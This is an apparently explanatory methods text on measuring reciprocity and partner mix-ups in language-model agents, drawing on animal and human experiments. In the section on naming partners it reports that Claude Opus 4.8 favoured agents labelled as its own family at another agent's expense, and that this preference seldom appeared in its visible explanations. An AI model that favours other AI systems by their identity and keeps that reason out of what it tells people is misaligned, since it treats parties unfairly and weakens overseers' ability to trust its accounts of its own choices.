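On average, n is K, so the agent next meets Ash K rounds later, with K − 1 filler rounds in between.

| Number of partners | Average rounds until the next meeting | Next meeting is in the very next round | Next meeting is more than 10 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 12.5% | 26.3% |

If an agent reciprocates less with eight partners than with two, the experimenter cannot tell whether it has trouble with the number of partners or with the longer delay. A fixed rotation has the same problem, because with K partners it always puts K − 1 filler rounds between meetings with the same partner. With two partners, random pairing also wastes half the trials, because they immediately follow a meeting with the same partner and so cannot separate direct reciprocity from echoing.

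Research on people shows that the delay can matter. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* reports an experiment in which people cooperated more in larger groups but reciprocated less. The researchers compared six explanations, each assuming perfect, fading or no memory, with or without greater generosity in larger groups. Fading memory without extra generosity fitted best, though by a small margin. On average, the estimated memory trace of a partner's choice had almost gone after about ten trials. The table shows how much more often the delay would exceed ten trials in an eight-partner experiment with random pairing.

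The remedy is to vary the two factors separately. Each entry below is a six-round history, and the agent faces Ash in round 7:

| | One filler round | Three filler rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners | Elm, Elm, Elm, Elm, Ash, Elm | Elm, Elm, Ash, Elm, Elm, Elm |
| Four partners | Elm, Oak, Yew, Elm, Ash, Oak | Elm, Oak, Ash, Yew, Elm, Oak |

A coin toss decides Ash's move. Elm's move in round 1 is always the opposite, which keeps the total number of cooperative moves the same, and the remaining moves follow one fixed script. Within each column, the two histories contain the same moves in the same order and differ only in the names. A smaller effect of Ash's move in the bottom row would therefore be due to the number of partners, while a smaller effect in the right-hand column would be due to the delay.

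The remaining difference between the rows is that the agent has met Elm five times in the two-partner histories and twice in the four-partner ones. Adding partners must change either the length of the history or the number of meetings with each partner, because the length is the sum of those meetings. Keeping the length constant is usually better for language models, since a longer history also means more text.

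### What to call the partners

A language model can tell partners apart only by the information about them in its prompt, normally their names. These names can influence its choices regardless of what the partners did.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how readily five models helped other models. In one setting, two agents bought supplies from a single budget, which Claude Opus 4.8 held. It could pay for everything on the other agent's list only by leaving at least one item on its own list unbought. The other agent had nothing to offer, so there was no favour to repay or hope for. That agent was either another Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The researchers told the budget holder that it was dealing with one or the other, whether or not this was true, and ran 80 sessions of each combination of real and stated identity. The table shows how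 often the budget holder paid for the other agent's list.

| Actual model | Shown as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

Across both rows, the agent paid in 55.0% of sessions when it saw the label "Claude Opus 4.8" and in 20.6% when it saw "GPT-5.5". The other agent's true identity made almost no difference (36.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.8% for GPT-5.5). In a similar setting where two agents shared computing capacity and all labels were true, Claude Opus 4.8 gave some capacity to another Claude Opus 4.8 in 75% of sessions and to the other four models in 26%.

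A bias this large could easily be mistaken for reciprocity. Suppose an experimenter labels the partner who last cooperated "Claude Opus 4.8" and the one who last defected "GPT-5.5". An agent with the same bias would cooperate with the first partner about 34 percentage points more often, even if it ignored both partners' records. If the labels were swapped, the bias could hide real reciprocity.

The preference also differs between models, so an experimenter cannot subtract a standard correction. Averaged across seven settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured its own family too, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. The agents' explanations do not reliably reveal the preference either. When Cassel and colleagues repeated the computing test with 40 pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, the agent with the capacity mentioned model identity in summaries of its reasoning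 in 21 sessions, but in its visible text in only one.

These experiments involved one partner at a time and did not test reciprocity. Cassel and colleagues point out that the same bias could lead an agent to treat model families differently when several are present at once, and an interleaved test with model names would create that situation.

Swapping the names between records in half the trials cancels an average preference for one name, but it can't recover sensitivity lost to the labels. If an agent cooperates with every partner labelled "Claude" whatever that partner did, half the trials give no information about reciprocity. It is better to use labels that suggest nothing about what the partners are, and to swap those too.

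Short, ordinary words such as Ash and Elm are suitable partner names if they have similar token counts. "Partner C" and "Partner D" are poor choices when C and D also stand for moves, and numbers may suggest a ranking. The rest of the prompt should be equally neutral. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that the neighbours were human and report that this substantially affected the agents' behaviour.

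### Echoing and passing on a favour

The table lists the same predictions for echoing and generalized reciprocity. More partners and more trials of the same kind do not help distinguish them, because in every round the latest move is also the latest thing anyone did to the agent.

The experimenter can distinguish an agent that echoes the last move in the record from one that passes on the treatment it last received by adding a round that the agent only reads about. Suppose Yew defects against the agent, and the next line of the record reports that Oak cooperated with Elm. The agent that echoes will then cooperate with whomever it faces, while the one that passes on its own treatment will defect.

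Even then, an agent that deliberately passes on the treatment it received looks the same as one that mixes up its partners, since an agent that mistakes Yew's record for Ash's also defects against Ash. Reiter and colleagues call both crosstalk and write γ for its probability. They note that people who have just received help often choose to help someone else, and that people with limited working memory may reward the wrong person. Their model produces the same behaviour in both cases, so choices alone cannot distinguish them. Asking the agent what Ash did last can at least show whether it has Ash's record right.

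## How are mix-ups between partners modelled and measured?

In the model by Reiter and colleagues, a player with a crosstalk rate γ of 0 never mixes up its partners, and one with a γ of 1 always acts on its record of whoever it met last. The researchers used γ in simulations and did not estimate it from anyone's choices, but conflict trials make such an estimate possible.

### The crosstalk model

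Every player in the model has a *reactive strategy*, which consists of two probabilities, p and q. The player cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated last time and with probability q if its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q between 0 and 1, so it forgives some defections.

The player uses the same p and q for everyone but keeps a separate state, C or D, for each partner. A round with Ash has three steps:

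1. With probability 1 − γ, the player consults its state for Ash. With probability γ, it consults its state for the partner it met last.
2. It cooperates if that state is C and defects if it is D, while Ash makes a move of its own.
3. If Ash cooperated, the player sets its state for Ash to C with probability p. If Ash defected, it does so with probability q. Otherwise it sets the state to D.

### Estimating γ from choices

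The estimator below is not in the paper by Reiter and colleagues, but it follows from their model in a few lines. When the current partner's last move agrees with the latest move by anyone else, it doesn't matter which record the agent consults. These trials therefore give p and q directly. On conflict trials, let x be the cooperation rate when the current partner cooperated and someone else has since defected, and let y be the rate when the current partner defected and someone else has since cooperated:

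x = (1 − γ)p + γq

y = (1 − γ)q + γp

Rearranging the first line gives

γ = (p − x) / (p − q)

so γ is how far x has fallen from p towards q, as a fraction of the whole distance. Adding the two lines gives a check on the model:

x + y = p + q

Here is an invented example:

| Current partner's last move | Latest move by anyone else | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | p = 0.92 |
| C | D | x = 0.70 |
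| D | C | y = 0.27 |
| D | D | q = 0.05 |

The estimate of γ is 0.22/0.87, or about 0.25, so this agent acts on the wrong record about a quarter of the time. With that value, the model predicts a y of 0.27, which matches the table. If y had been 0.05, other partners' defections would be reducing the agent's cooperation with Ash, but their cooperation would not be increasing its cooperation with Elm. An agent that simply confused the two records would not show such an imbalance.

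The check also distinguishes the two agents that had identical average effects in the interleaved test. The agent that reciprocates on half its choices and echoes on the other half has x + y = 1 and p + q = 1, so it passes, with a γ of 0.5. The strict agent, which cooperates only if both moves were cooperative, has x + y = 0 and p + q = 1, so it fails, and γ does not correctly describe its behaviour.

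The last two rows of the table provide a second estimate, (y − q)/(p − q). The average of the two estimates equals

γ = outsider effect / (partner effect + outsider effect)

With 200 independent trials in each cell, the standard error in the example is about 0.04 if the experimenter uses x alone and 0.03 if the experimenter averages the two estimates. The check is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.05 for x + y − p − q. At 200 trials per cell, it will detect a strict agent but may miss a mild departure from the model.

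Dividing by p − q makes the estimate of γ imprecise when an agent hardly responds to its partners. If p and q were the 2.1% and 1.0% that Affonso measured for GPT-5 Nano, the standard error of the x-based estimate would be about 1.3 with 200 trials per cell, which is more than the range of γ. An agent that ignores what its partners do has no measurable crosstalk rate, so the experimenter should report p − q alongside any estimate of γ.

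### Counting runs, not choices

The standard errors above are for independent trials, but choices within a run are usually correlated. Suppose the 200 trials in each cell come from 20 runs of 10 trials, and any two trials in a run have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 200 trials contain about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the standard error of the x-based estimate rises from 0.04 to about 0.07.

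Han and colleagues faced this problem with their ten-round games, in which the two agents also influenced each other. They drew 1,500 random samples of whole games from their data, with replacement, and recalculated their figures for each sample. They used the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. The same procedure works for γ if the experimenter draws whole runs.

Analysing runs separately also shows how mix-ups are distributed across them. An overall γ of 0.25 could mean that the agent confuses its partners on a quarter of its choices in every run, or on every choice in a quarter of the runs and never in the rest. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same prompt, γ is the share of transcripts that lead it to confuse its partners.

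### Adding other influences with a regression

When the experimenter has not scripted every move, a regression can estimate several influences at once. In its simplest form, with each move coded as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, it is

P(cooperate) = β₀ + β₁ × current partner's last move + β₂ × latest other move + β₃ × agent's own last move + β₄ × tally

where the tally is the share of cooperative moves in the rest of the record. Under the crosstalk model, β₀ is q, β₁ is (1 − γ)(p − q), β₂ is γ(p − q), and the last two coefficients are 0. The crosstalk rate is therefore β₂/(β₁ + β₂). In the example, the equation is 0.05 + 0.65 × partner + 0.22 × other, which again gives a γ of 0.25. Multiplying the first two moves together and adding the product as a further term provides the check, because its coefficient equals p + q − x − y and should be 0.

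Researchers often prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no choices because it keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. But its coefficients measure changes in log-odds, so their ratio is not γ. For the four rates in the example, the same calculation in log-odds gives 0.33 instead of 0.25. It also produces a non-zero product term, even though the data fit the crosstalk model exactly. Researchers who use logistic regression should convert the results back into four predicted probabilities before calculating γ.

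The equation includes a term for the agent's own last move, with coefficient β₃, because persistence can look like crosstalk. If Yew plays tit-for-tat, Yew's latest move repeats what the agent did to Yew one meeting earlier. An agent that cooperates and defects in long stretches will therefore tend to match Yew's latest move, no matter which partner it faces next. Without β₃, much of this correlation would appear in β₂. Scripting Yew's moves by coin toss avoids the problem.

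Han and colleagues separated persistence from reciprocity in games with a single partner, using the same algebra as for conflict trials. They sorted each choice by the agent's own last move (first letter) and the partner's last move (second letter):

reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]

persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

p_CD − p_DC = persistence − reciprocity

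The third contrast, *matching*, is the remaining combination of the four rates. It measures whether the agent cooperates more when the two players' last moves were the same, as the win-stay, lose-shift strategy does. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two contrasts.

Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five models. The gap ranged from 0.046 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.092) to 0.844 for Qwen3 235B. These agents had no second partner, so the results don't measure their crosstalk rates. They suggest, however, that a study of freely chosen moves with several partners should include the agent's own last move. That increases the number of cells from four to eight, and some may be nearly empty in a highly cooperative group, so scripting the agent's past moves is usually easier.

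### People who play two games at once

The concurrent-games experiment by Rossetti and colleagues provides enough data for a rough estimate of γ in people. They recruited 316 students in the UK. In the "high" game, a player could give up 2 points for the other player to receive 4. In the "low" game, the other player received 3. Students played either one game, both games with the same partner, or both with different partners. Play lasted at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance of taking place.

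Rossetti and colleagues fitted a linear regression predicting the students' choices from the moves they received in the previous round of both games. The table converts the coefficients into cooperation rates and adds the γ that the formula above would give.

| Partners and game | Both moves C | Only this game's move C | Only the other game's move C | Both moves D | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
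| Different, high | 85.8% | 84.2% | 30.0% | 20.5% | 0.08 |
| Different, low | 81.6% | 72.3% | 23.3% | 21.0% | 0.10 |
| Same, high | 90.5% | 64.8% | 38.7% | 19.8% | 0.32 |
| Same, low | 87.7% | 44.5% | 33.8% | 18.1% | 0.42 |

Students with two different partners mostly did not mix them up. The estimates of 0.08 and 0.10 are rough, because the regression had no term for the student's own last move and the partners' moves were unscripted. Both partners also moved in the same round, which made it easier to tell them apart than in an interleaved test, where several other moves come between a partner's act and the response.

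With the same partner in both games, the other game had much more influence. Confusion alone is an unlikely explanation, because a student could confuse the games whether or not the partners differed. But linking the games makes strategic sense only with the same partner, who can then expect to lose cooperation in both games after defecting in one. The last row also fails the check. Its two middle rates add to 78.3%, while the outer two add to 105.8%, and the product term in the regression was clearly different from 0 (p = 0.003). These students cooperated reliably only if their partner had cooperated in both games, which is the strict rule and not a mix-up.

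Overall cooperation rates would have been a misleading measure of crosstalk in this experiment. In the high game, students cooperated in 78.6% of rounds when it was their only game, 62.4% when they had a different partner in each game and 60.5% when they had the same partner in both. These differences were already present in the first round, when students had no past moves to confuse, so the drop with different partners can't simply be attributed to crosstalk. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may treat playing two games at once as a different kind of task.

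Other experiments also find that people link games with the same partner without cooperating more as a result. In *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), each participant played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with either one partner or two. Overall cooperation was no higher with one partner. In theory it should have been, because a player could discourage defection in the game where defecting had the higher payoff by threatening to stop cooperating in both. An earlier report on the experiment, *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021), explains that having one partner made both full cooperation and full defection more common, and these changes cancelled out. People often responded to a defection in one game by defecting in both, so cooperation in only one game became less likely.

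In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing the same risky option. Playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation, coordination and earnings. Many participants punished a partner only in the game where the partner had deviated. Such punishment was too weak to prevent deviations, while occasional punishment across games disrupted both games.

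If two games in one context involve the same partner, an AI agent may have a good reason to let one influence the other. Such an influence is not necessarily a mix-up, so tests should estimate γ from games with different partners.

### Other ways to mix up partners

Reiter and colleagues also tried a version in which the player, with probability γ, mistakenly consults the record of a partner picked at random from everyone it plays with, instead of the record of its last partner. In the long run, the population behaved exactly as before, but a short test can give a very different estimate.

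Suppose that an agent in the interleaved test's schedule with Ash, Elm, Oak and Yew consults a random partner's record on half its choices. A quarter of those times, the record will belong to the current partner and cause no mistake. Sometimes it will belong to neither the current partner nor Yew, so the agent will make mistakes on the agreement trials too. Calculating over the four cells gives an estimated γ of 0.20 instead of 0.50, and the data still pass the check. To detect this kind of mistake, the experimenter can randomise every partner's last move and include each move as a separate term in the regression. If the agent only confuses the current partner with the latest one, the other partners' moves will have no effect.

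In a third version, the player combines the records instead of choosing between them. It calculates a score from the current partner's last move, with weight 1 − γ, and the average of all its partners' last moves, with weight γ. It then cooperates with probability p if the score exceeds a threshold and with probability q if not. With four partners and a threshold of 0.5, a player with a γ of 0.6 makes no mistakes. Even if Ash has cooperated and the other three have defected, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the player still treats Ash as a cooperator. A γ of 0.6 therefore means something quite different here than in the original version.

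Rossetti and colleagues also modelled *imperfect recall*, in which the player swaps the outcomes of its two games in memory, and *spillover*, in which the player remembers both partners correctly but tends to make the same move in both games. A swap changes nothing if both partners made the same move, or if the player would respond to either mixed outcome in the same way. Spillover is closer to persistence than to crosstalk, and it can reduce an agent's ability to treat partners differently even if its records are perfect. In simulations where players adjusted their strategies over time, each slightly reduced cooperation when the two games were with different partners. With the same partner in both games, imperfect recall increased cooperation, because it gave players another reason to insist on cooperation in both.

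Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, simulated larger groups whose members played games in two networks and could link the games only with partners they had in both. Linking increased cooperation when the networks overlapped enough and memory errors were fairly rare.

Models also differ in when a mix-up happens. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024), γ is the probability that a player, after meeting one partner, also updates its opinion of each of the others. Yew's defection can therefore immediately damage the player's record of Ash. In Reiter and colleagues' model, the record of Ash stays intact, and the mix-up happens later, when the player consults the wrong record.

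The two versions predict different results in a delayed test. If the player meets n other partners before it meets Ash again, the effect of Ash's last move is

- (1 − γ)(p − q) if the player consults the wrong record at the moment of choice
- (1 − γ)ⁿ(p − q) if each meeting can overwrite the record of Ash

With a γ of 0.25, both formulas leave 75% of the effect after one filler round. After three, the first leaves 75% and the second only 42%. An experimenter who measures γ at a single lag therefore cannot tell which formula is right. The first is perhaps more natural for a language model, because the transcript still contains Ash's move. But an agent that writes notes on its partners as it goes could also corrupt a record.

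### What mix-ups do to a group

Reiter and colleagues found that a single player who always defects eventually makes a whole group of tit-for-tat players defect, at any crosstalk rate γ above 0 and whatever the group's structure. The defector defects against a neighbour, who sometimes responds by defecting against somebody else. That player then retaliates and may pass the defection on again. Crosstalk can spread cooperation in the same way, but the defector keeps introducing new defections and nobody introduces new cooperation.

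A little forgiveness prevents this collapse. Suppose N players all meet each other, and all but one play generous tit-for-tat. Solving the equations that Reiter and colleagues give for the long run, the chance that one generous player is in state C towards another is

q(1 + k) / (q + k), where k = (1 − q)γ / (N − 1)

For tit-for-tat, q is 0, so the result is also 0. With 16 players, q = 1/3 and γ = 0.41, the result is 0.97, so the generous players still cooperate with each other nearly all the time.

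They can still do worse than the defector. The table shows the results of the same equations for a game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 3.

| γ | Cooperation received by the defector | Defector's points per round | Generous players' points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 0.20 | 45% | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| 0.41 | 58% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.60 | 68% | 2.04 | 1.68 |

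The generous players lose little as γ rises. Mainly, they mistake the defector for one of their cooperative partners more often, so it escapes punishment. When γ is above about 0.41, the defector earns more than they do, and players who copy successful strategies would start to defect.

The limit on γ depends on who meets whom. Reiter and colleagues found that generous players stay ahead up to a γ of 0.85 if the 16 players are arranged in a circle and play only with their two neighbours. With only two partners, a player's current partner is often also the last one it met, in which case consulting the last partner's record by mistake does no harm.

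The best amount of forgiveness also changes with γ. Without crosstalk, tit-for-tat does best against a lone defector. As γ rises from 0, players gain by forgiving more, which stops defection from spreading. Once mix-ups are common, players can no longer stop the spread and do better to forgive less, so that the defector earns less. Crosstalk also speeds the return to full cooperation after a single accidental defection in a group of generous players, because each mix-up gives them another chance to forgive.

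These results come from simple strategies, not language models, but they suggest that a γ of 0.25 could be tolerable among forgiving agents and disastrous among strict ones. An experimenter should therefore measure q as well.

### Mistake or choice?

The four cooperation rates, and so any estimate of γ, are the same whether an agent confuses its partners or deliberately passes on the treatment it received. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi treat γ purely as a choice, a part of each player's strategy that players can learn to raise or lower. They asked how forgiving a group can be before its members gain by defecting. For the game in the table, with 16 players and many rounds, full cooperation can last with a q of up to 0.67 if everyone reciprocates directly, but only up to 0.12 if everyone passes on the treatment they last received. The second limit falls further as the group grows.

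Passing favours on also made cooperation fragile in their simulations. When players mostly copied each other and rarely tried new strategies, direct reciprocators were sometimes replaced by players who cooperated just as much but passed favours on. This didn't lower anyone's payoff at first, because everyone was cooperating, but defectors could then take over. When players picked a random new strategy in about 10% of updates, cooperation through direct reciprocity prevailed.

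A high γ in a capable agent need not be a mistake, even though it would be a poor choice. Experiments show that people pass favours on, and Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi suggest that they may do so from motives such as empathy rather than for material gain. A language model trained on human writing could have learned the same habit.

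## What have these tests found in animals and people?

Experiments with rats provide the best evidence that an animal can return a favour to a particular partner after dealing with others. Dogs in a similar experiment helped strangers about as much as they helped dogs that had helped them. People keep track of several partners, but their response to what a partner did weakens as other encounters intervene. Most of these results could have a simpler explanation, often because live partners are harder to script than text.

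### Rats with four partners

In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021) tested 24 female Norway rats in a cage divided by a wire mesh. A rat on one side could pull a stick to bring an oat flake within reach of the rat on the other side, but got no food itself.

On each of four days, the focal rat spent seven minutes next to a different partner, which either fed it or didn't. In one treatment, CCCD, the first three partners cooperated and the fourth defected. In the other, DDDC, the first three defected and the fourth cooperated. On day five, the focal rat met one of the four again and could feed it. Every rat went through both treatments, 15 days apart, and was tested each time with the partner from the same day of the sequence. For example, a rat tested with its day-two partner could feed a former cooperator after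 CCCD and a former defector after DDDC.

Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more food to the former cooperator than to the former defector. Based on the researchers' statistical model, former cooperators received an estimated 2.7 times as much food, approximately (95% interval 1.9 to 3.9). The rats also started pulling sooner for cooperators, after a median of 7 seconds, compared with 107 seconds for defectors. Cooperators that had given more food tended to get more back (rank correlation 0.49).

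Kettler and colleagues detected no effect of the last encounter before the test (p = 0.12). But in both treatments, the last partner did the opposite of what most partners had done. A rat that responds to its last partner gives more food after DDDC, while one that responds to the overall tally gives more after CCCD. Comparing the treatments measures only the difference between these two influences, so they could cancel out.

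The table shows which of its two test partners a rat should feed more under each rule:

| Day the rat met its test partner | Rats | Direct reciprocity | Latest treatment | Overall tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 18 | cooperator | defector | cooperator |
| 4 | 6 | cooperator | cooperator | defector |

The results clearly contradict a rule based only on the latest treatment, which predicts that 18 rats would favour the defector. At most three did. The tally is harder to exclude, because its predictions differ from those of direct reciprocity only for the six rats tested with their day-four partner. At least three of those six favoured the cooperator, since 21 of the 24 rats did so overall and only 18 were in the other group. This counts against a strict tally rule, but six animals is a very small sample.

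A better set of sequences would be CCDD, CDDC, DCCD and DDCC, with the day-one partner as the test partner. That partner's move and the latest move would then vary independently, while each sequence would still contain two Cs and two Ds.

Kettler and colleagues report that the day on which a rat had met its test partner had no detectable effect on the total amount of food (p = 0.99). If rats forget favours, however, the gap between cooperators and defectors should shrink with time. The researchers tested for this separately and estimated that the gap was smaller by 0.31 for each extra day of delay (standard error 0.21, p = 0.14), on a logarithmic scale where the average gap was 1.01. With only six rats at each delay, the experiment can neither establish that the response fades nor rule it out.

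The researchers also chose the rats that had pulled most often in training as cooperators and those that had pulled least as defectors, instead of assigning the roles at random. They blocked the defectors' trays. On day five, a focal rat might have responded to some other difference between the partners, such as how active they were, without remembering who had fed it.

Other experiments make this less likely. In one that Schweinfurth and Call describe, rats that had received food in another rat's presence, but not from that rat, did not give that rat food in return. They also report that rats, like tit-for-tat, respond to their last encounter with each partner rather than adding up several. Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024) found in *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help* that rats preferred to work with partners that had earlier freed them from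 a trap, whether or not they were related.

Vampire bats seem to reciprocate differently. They regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and hungry bats receive it mostly from those they have fed before. Schweinfurth and Call think bats form lasting bonds through repeated help, so that favours balance out over a long period. A test that measures only the response to a partner's last act could miss this kind of reciprocity.

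### Helping strangers after receiving help

Rats also help strangers more often after other rats have helped them. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) gave 19 female rats five days with three different partners that either helped them or did not. On day six, each rat could pull to feed a stranger. The rats pulled 21% more often after receiving help than after receiving none (a median of 0.86 pulls per minute against 0.71, p = 0.014).

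Food alone cannot explain this. The rats that received no help got the same eight oat flakes each day, but only after the experimenter had removed the partner. The rats also hadn't simply become keener to pull, because they pulled equally rarely after both treatments when they were alone in the cage.

Rutte and Taborsky also cite a follow-up in which rats were 50.7% more likely to help a known helper than they were to help a stranger after others had helped them. Schweinfurth and Call report a difference of "over 20%" in food given for the same follow-up. The two figures may come from different measures, but both show rats helping the known helper more.

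Rutte and Taborsky suggest that rats use what they know about a partner when they can, and otherwise rely on their general experience. This would explain why the way rats were last treated affected how they treated a stranger but had no clear effect in the four-partner experiment, where every test partner was familiar. However, Schweinfurth and Call report that male rats return favours directly but do not pass them on to others.

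An AI agent could follow the same two-part rule. It might respond correctly to Ash and Elm in the name-swap test and still defect against a new partner because Yew had just defected. A test of whether an agent passes on the treatment it receives should therefore include strangers as well as familiar partners.

### Dogs, and what a missing difference can show

Gfrerer and Taborsky (2017), in *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, tested 21 male Belgian shepherds from the Swiss military. A dog could pull a rope to bring food to the dog in the neighbouring kennel. In the first experiment, 11 dogs either received help or did not over two days. On the third day, each could pull for a dog it had met on those days or for a stranger.

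Receiving help made the dogs pull more for the partner that had helped them (p = 0.008) and for strangers (p = 0.027), with no detectable preference for the helper (p = 0.744). A second experiment with ten other dogs compared former helpers with strangers directly and again found no difference (p = 0.39). Only one of the 21 dogs pulled when the neighbouring kennel was empty, so they were not pulling for its own sake.

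The increase in help for strangers is good evidence of generalized reciprocity. The lack of a preference for former helpers is much weaker evidence against direct reciprocity, because a sample of ten or eleven dogs is large enough to detect only a strong preference. In a simple test that counts how many of ten dogs favour each partner, at least nine must favour the same one to give p < 0.05. If three in four dogs would really pull more for a former helper, the test would reach that threshold only 24% of the time.

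Gfrerer and Taborsky used a more sensitive test that takes account of the size of each dog's preference. Even so, with ten dogs, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average preference only if it were about as large as the standard deviation of the preference across dogs. A confidence interval would be more informative than the p-value. An interval from half a pull in favour of strangers to half a pull in favour of helpers would rule out all but a small average preference, while one that ran to three pulls each way would leave open a large preference in either direction.

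Each test also ended after seven pulls, so a dog that reached seven with both partners would show no preference, even if it would have kept pulling longer for one of them.

The main problem is that no dog met both a helper and a non-helper before the same test, and a larger sample would not solve it. Direct reciprocity gives a dog no reason to refuse a stranger, and tit-for-tat also cooperates with a new partner. To see whether dogs treat partners individually, the researchers could have let each dog receive help from one partner and none from another, then tested it with each.

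### People who meet their partners in random order

The 83 people in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* each played 180 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with up to five partners at a time. They saw their partners' faces but no record of past moves. They thought they were playing with each other, but their partners were computer programs. In most rounds, the computer picked one of the current partners at random. A new partner joined in about 10% of rounds, and after about 20% of rounds either side could end the relationship.

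Participants cooperated in 57% of rounds and repeated their current partner's last move in 70%. As the group grew, they cooperated more but reciprocated less. They also reciprocated less when more rounds had passed since they last met the partner.

The 70% is a rate of matching moves, not a reciprocity index. Someone who always cooperates would also match 70% of their partners' moves if those partners cooperated 70% of the time. The programs also responded to the participants, which can inflate this rate as it does the index. The decline with distance is more informative than the overall rate, because a fixed tendency to cooperate would not by itself cause it.

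Cooperating made groups larger, which could also explain some of the correlation between group size and cooperation. Programs were more likely to leave participants who had recently defected, and newcomers arrived half as often after two defections in a row.

The researchers explained their results with a model in which people gradually lose track of what a partner did. If a person last met the partner d rounds ago, the remaining memory trace is

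trace = k^d

where k lies between 0 (no memory) and 1 (perfect memory). When d is 1, the person met the same partner in the previous round, with no filler in between. The researchers estimated k at 0.638, so the trace is 0.64 after one round, 0.11 after five and 0.01 after ten.

The model converts the trace into a level of confidence:

confidence in the remembered move = ½ + ½ × trace

The person is certain what the partner did if the trace is full. If there is no trace, cooperation and defection seem equally likely to the person, and the partner's record has no influence.

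### How forgetting exposes a default

A person who cannot tell what a partner did still has to choose. In the model, the person then falls back on a default tendency, which differs from one person to another. If we leave out the person's expectations about what the partner will do next, the researchers' average estimates reduce the model to

value of cooperating = b ± 2.24 × trace

with a plus sign if the partner cooperated last time and a minus sign if it defected. The default tendency is b, and the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−value)).

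The table shows this formula's results for two invented people, one who leans towards cooperating (b = 1) and one who leans towards defecting (b = −1). The overall rates are for a case in which half of the partners cooperated last time.

| Rounds since last meeting | Leans towards cooperating: after C | after D | overall | Leans towards defecting: after C | after D | overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
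| 1 | 92% | 39% | 66% | 61% | 8% | 34% |
| 5 | 78% | 68% | 73% | 32% | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% | 73% | 27% | 26% | 27% |

Forgetting can change how often people cooperate over the rounds without making them kinder or more selfish. Someone who cooperates by default cooperates more as they forget which partners to punish for defecting, while someone who defects by default cooperates less as they forget which partners to reward for cooperating. People in larger groups wait longer between meetings with the same partner and have more time to forget, so cooperation can rise with group size even if nobody becomes more generous.

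The participants partly fit this picture. The 23 who defected more often than they cooperated did so even more as the distance between meetings grew, though group size seemed to make little difference to them. For the whole sample, the paper's results section reports a small negative effect of distance on cooperation, but its discussion describes cooperation increasing with distance.

The evidence that memory fades is much stronger than the evidence against people becoming more generous in larger groups. Assuming perfect memory made the model's fit 518 points worse on the researchers' scale, where they treat a difference of 8 points as meaningful. Allowing for the extra generosity made it only 10 points worse. Brain scans of some participants also linked the model's measure of forgetting to activity in areas involved in recognising faces and recalling events. But that measure always rises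 with the number of rounds since the last meeting, so the scans cannot show that forgetting was responsible.

### Do people forget, or stop using what they remember?

The researchers inferred memory from participants' choices and never asked them what their partners had done. They acknowledge that a longer gap might make people more forgiving even if they remember their partners' actions perfectly.

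An earlier experiment tested memory directly, without a game. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, showed 216 people a series of faces, each with a name and a randomly chosen action, either "cooperates" or "does not cooperate". Whenever a face came up again, participants had to recall that person's last action, and they earned €0.05 for each correct answer. They then saw a new action for the same face.

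The error rate was 9.5% with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24.0% with fifteen. Guessing every time would give 50% errors, so 24% is about what we would expect if people guessed half the time. The number of earlier encounters with each partner, which ranged from 5 to 15, had no effect.

The researchers also fitted curves showing how errors grew with the number of other partners seen in between. The table compares the curve for ten or fifteen partners with the doubt (1 minus the confidence defined above) implied by the memory-decay model.

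| Rounds since last meeting | Doubt in the memory-decay model | Errors when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 45% | 19% |
| 10 | 49% | 23% |

After ten rounds, people in the game chose as if they barely remembered what their partner had done, while people in a recall task still answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, and those in the recall task had nothing else to do and were paid for remembering. Still, the gap suggests that k partly measures how much people use a memory, as well as how much of it they retain. A language model could also report a partner's last move correctly and then ignore it, so experimenters need to record its choices and test its recall.

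Stevens and colleagues also provide evidence that tracking more partners makes recall harder, even when the number of intervening encounters is the same. After four intervening partners, their curves show an error rate of 10% for people tracking five partners and 19% for those tracking ten or fifteen.

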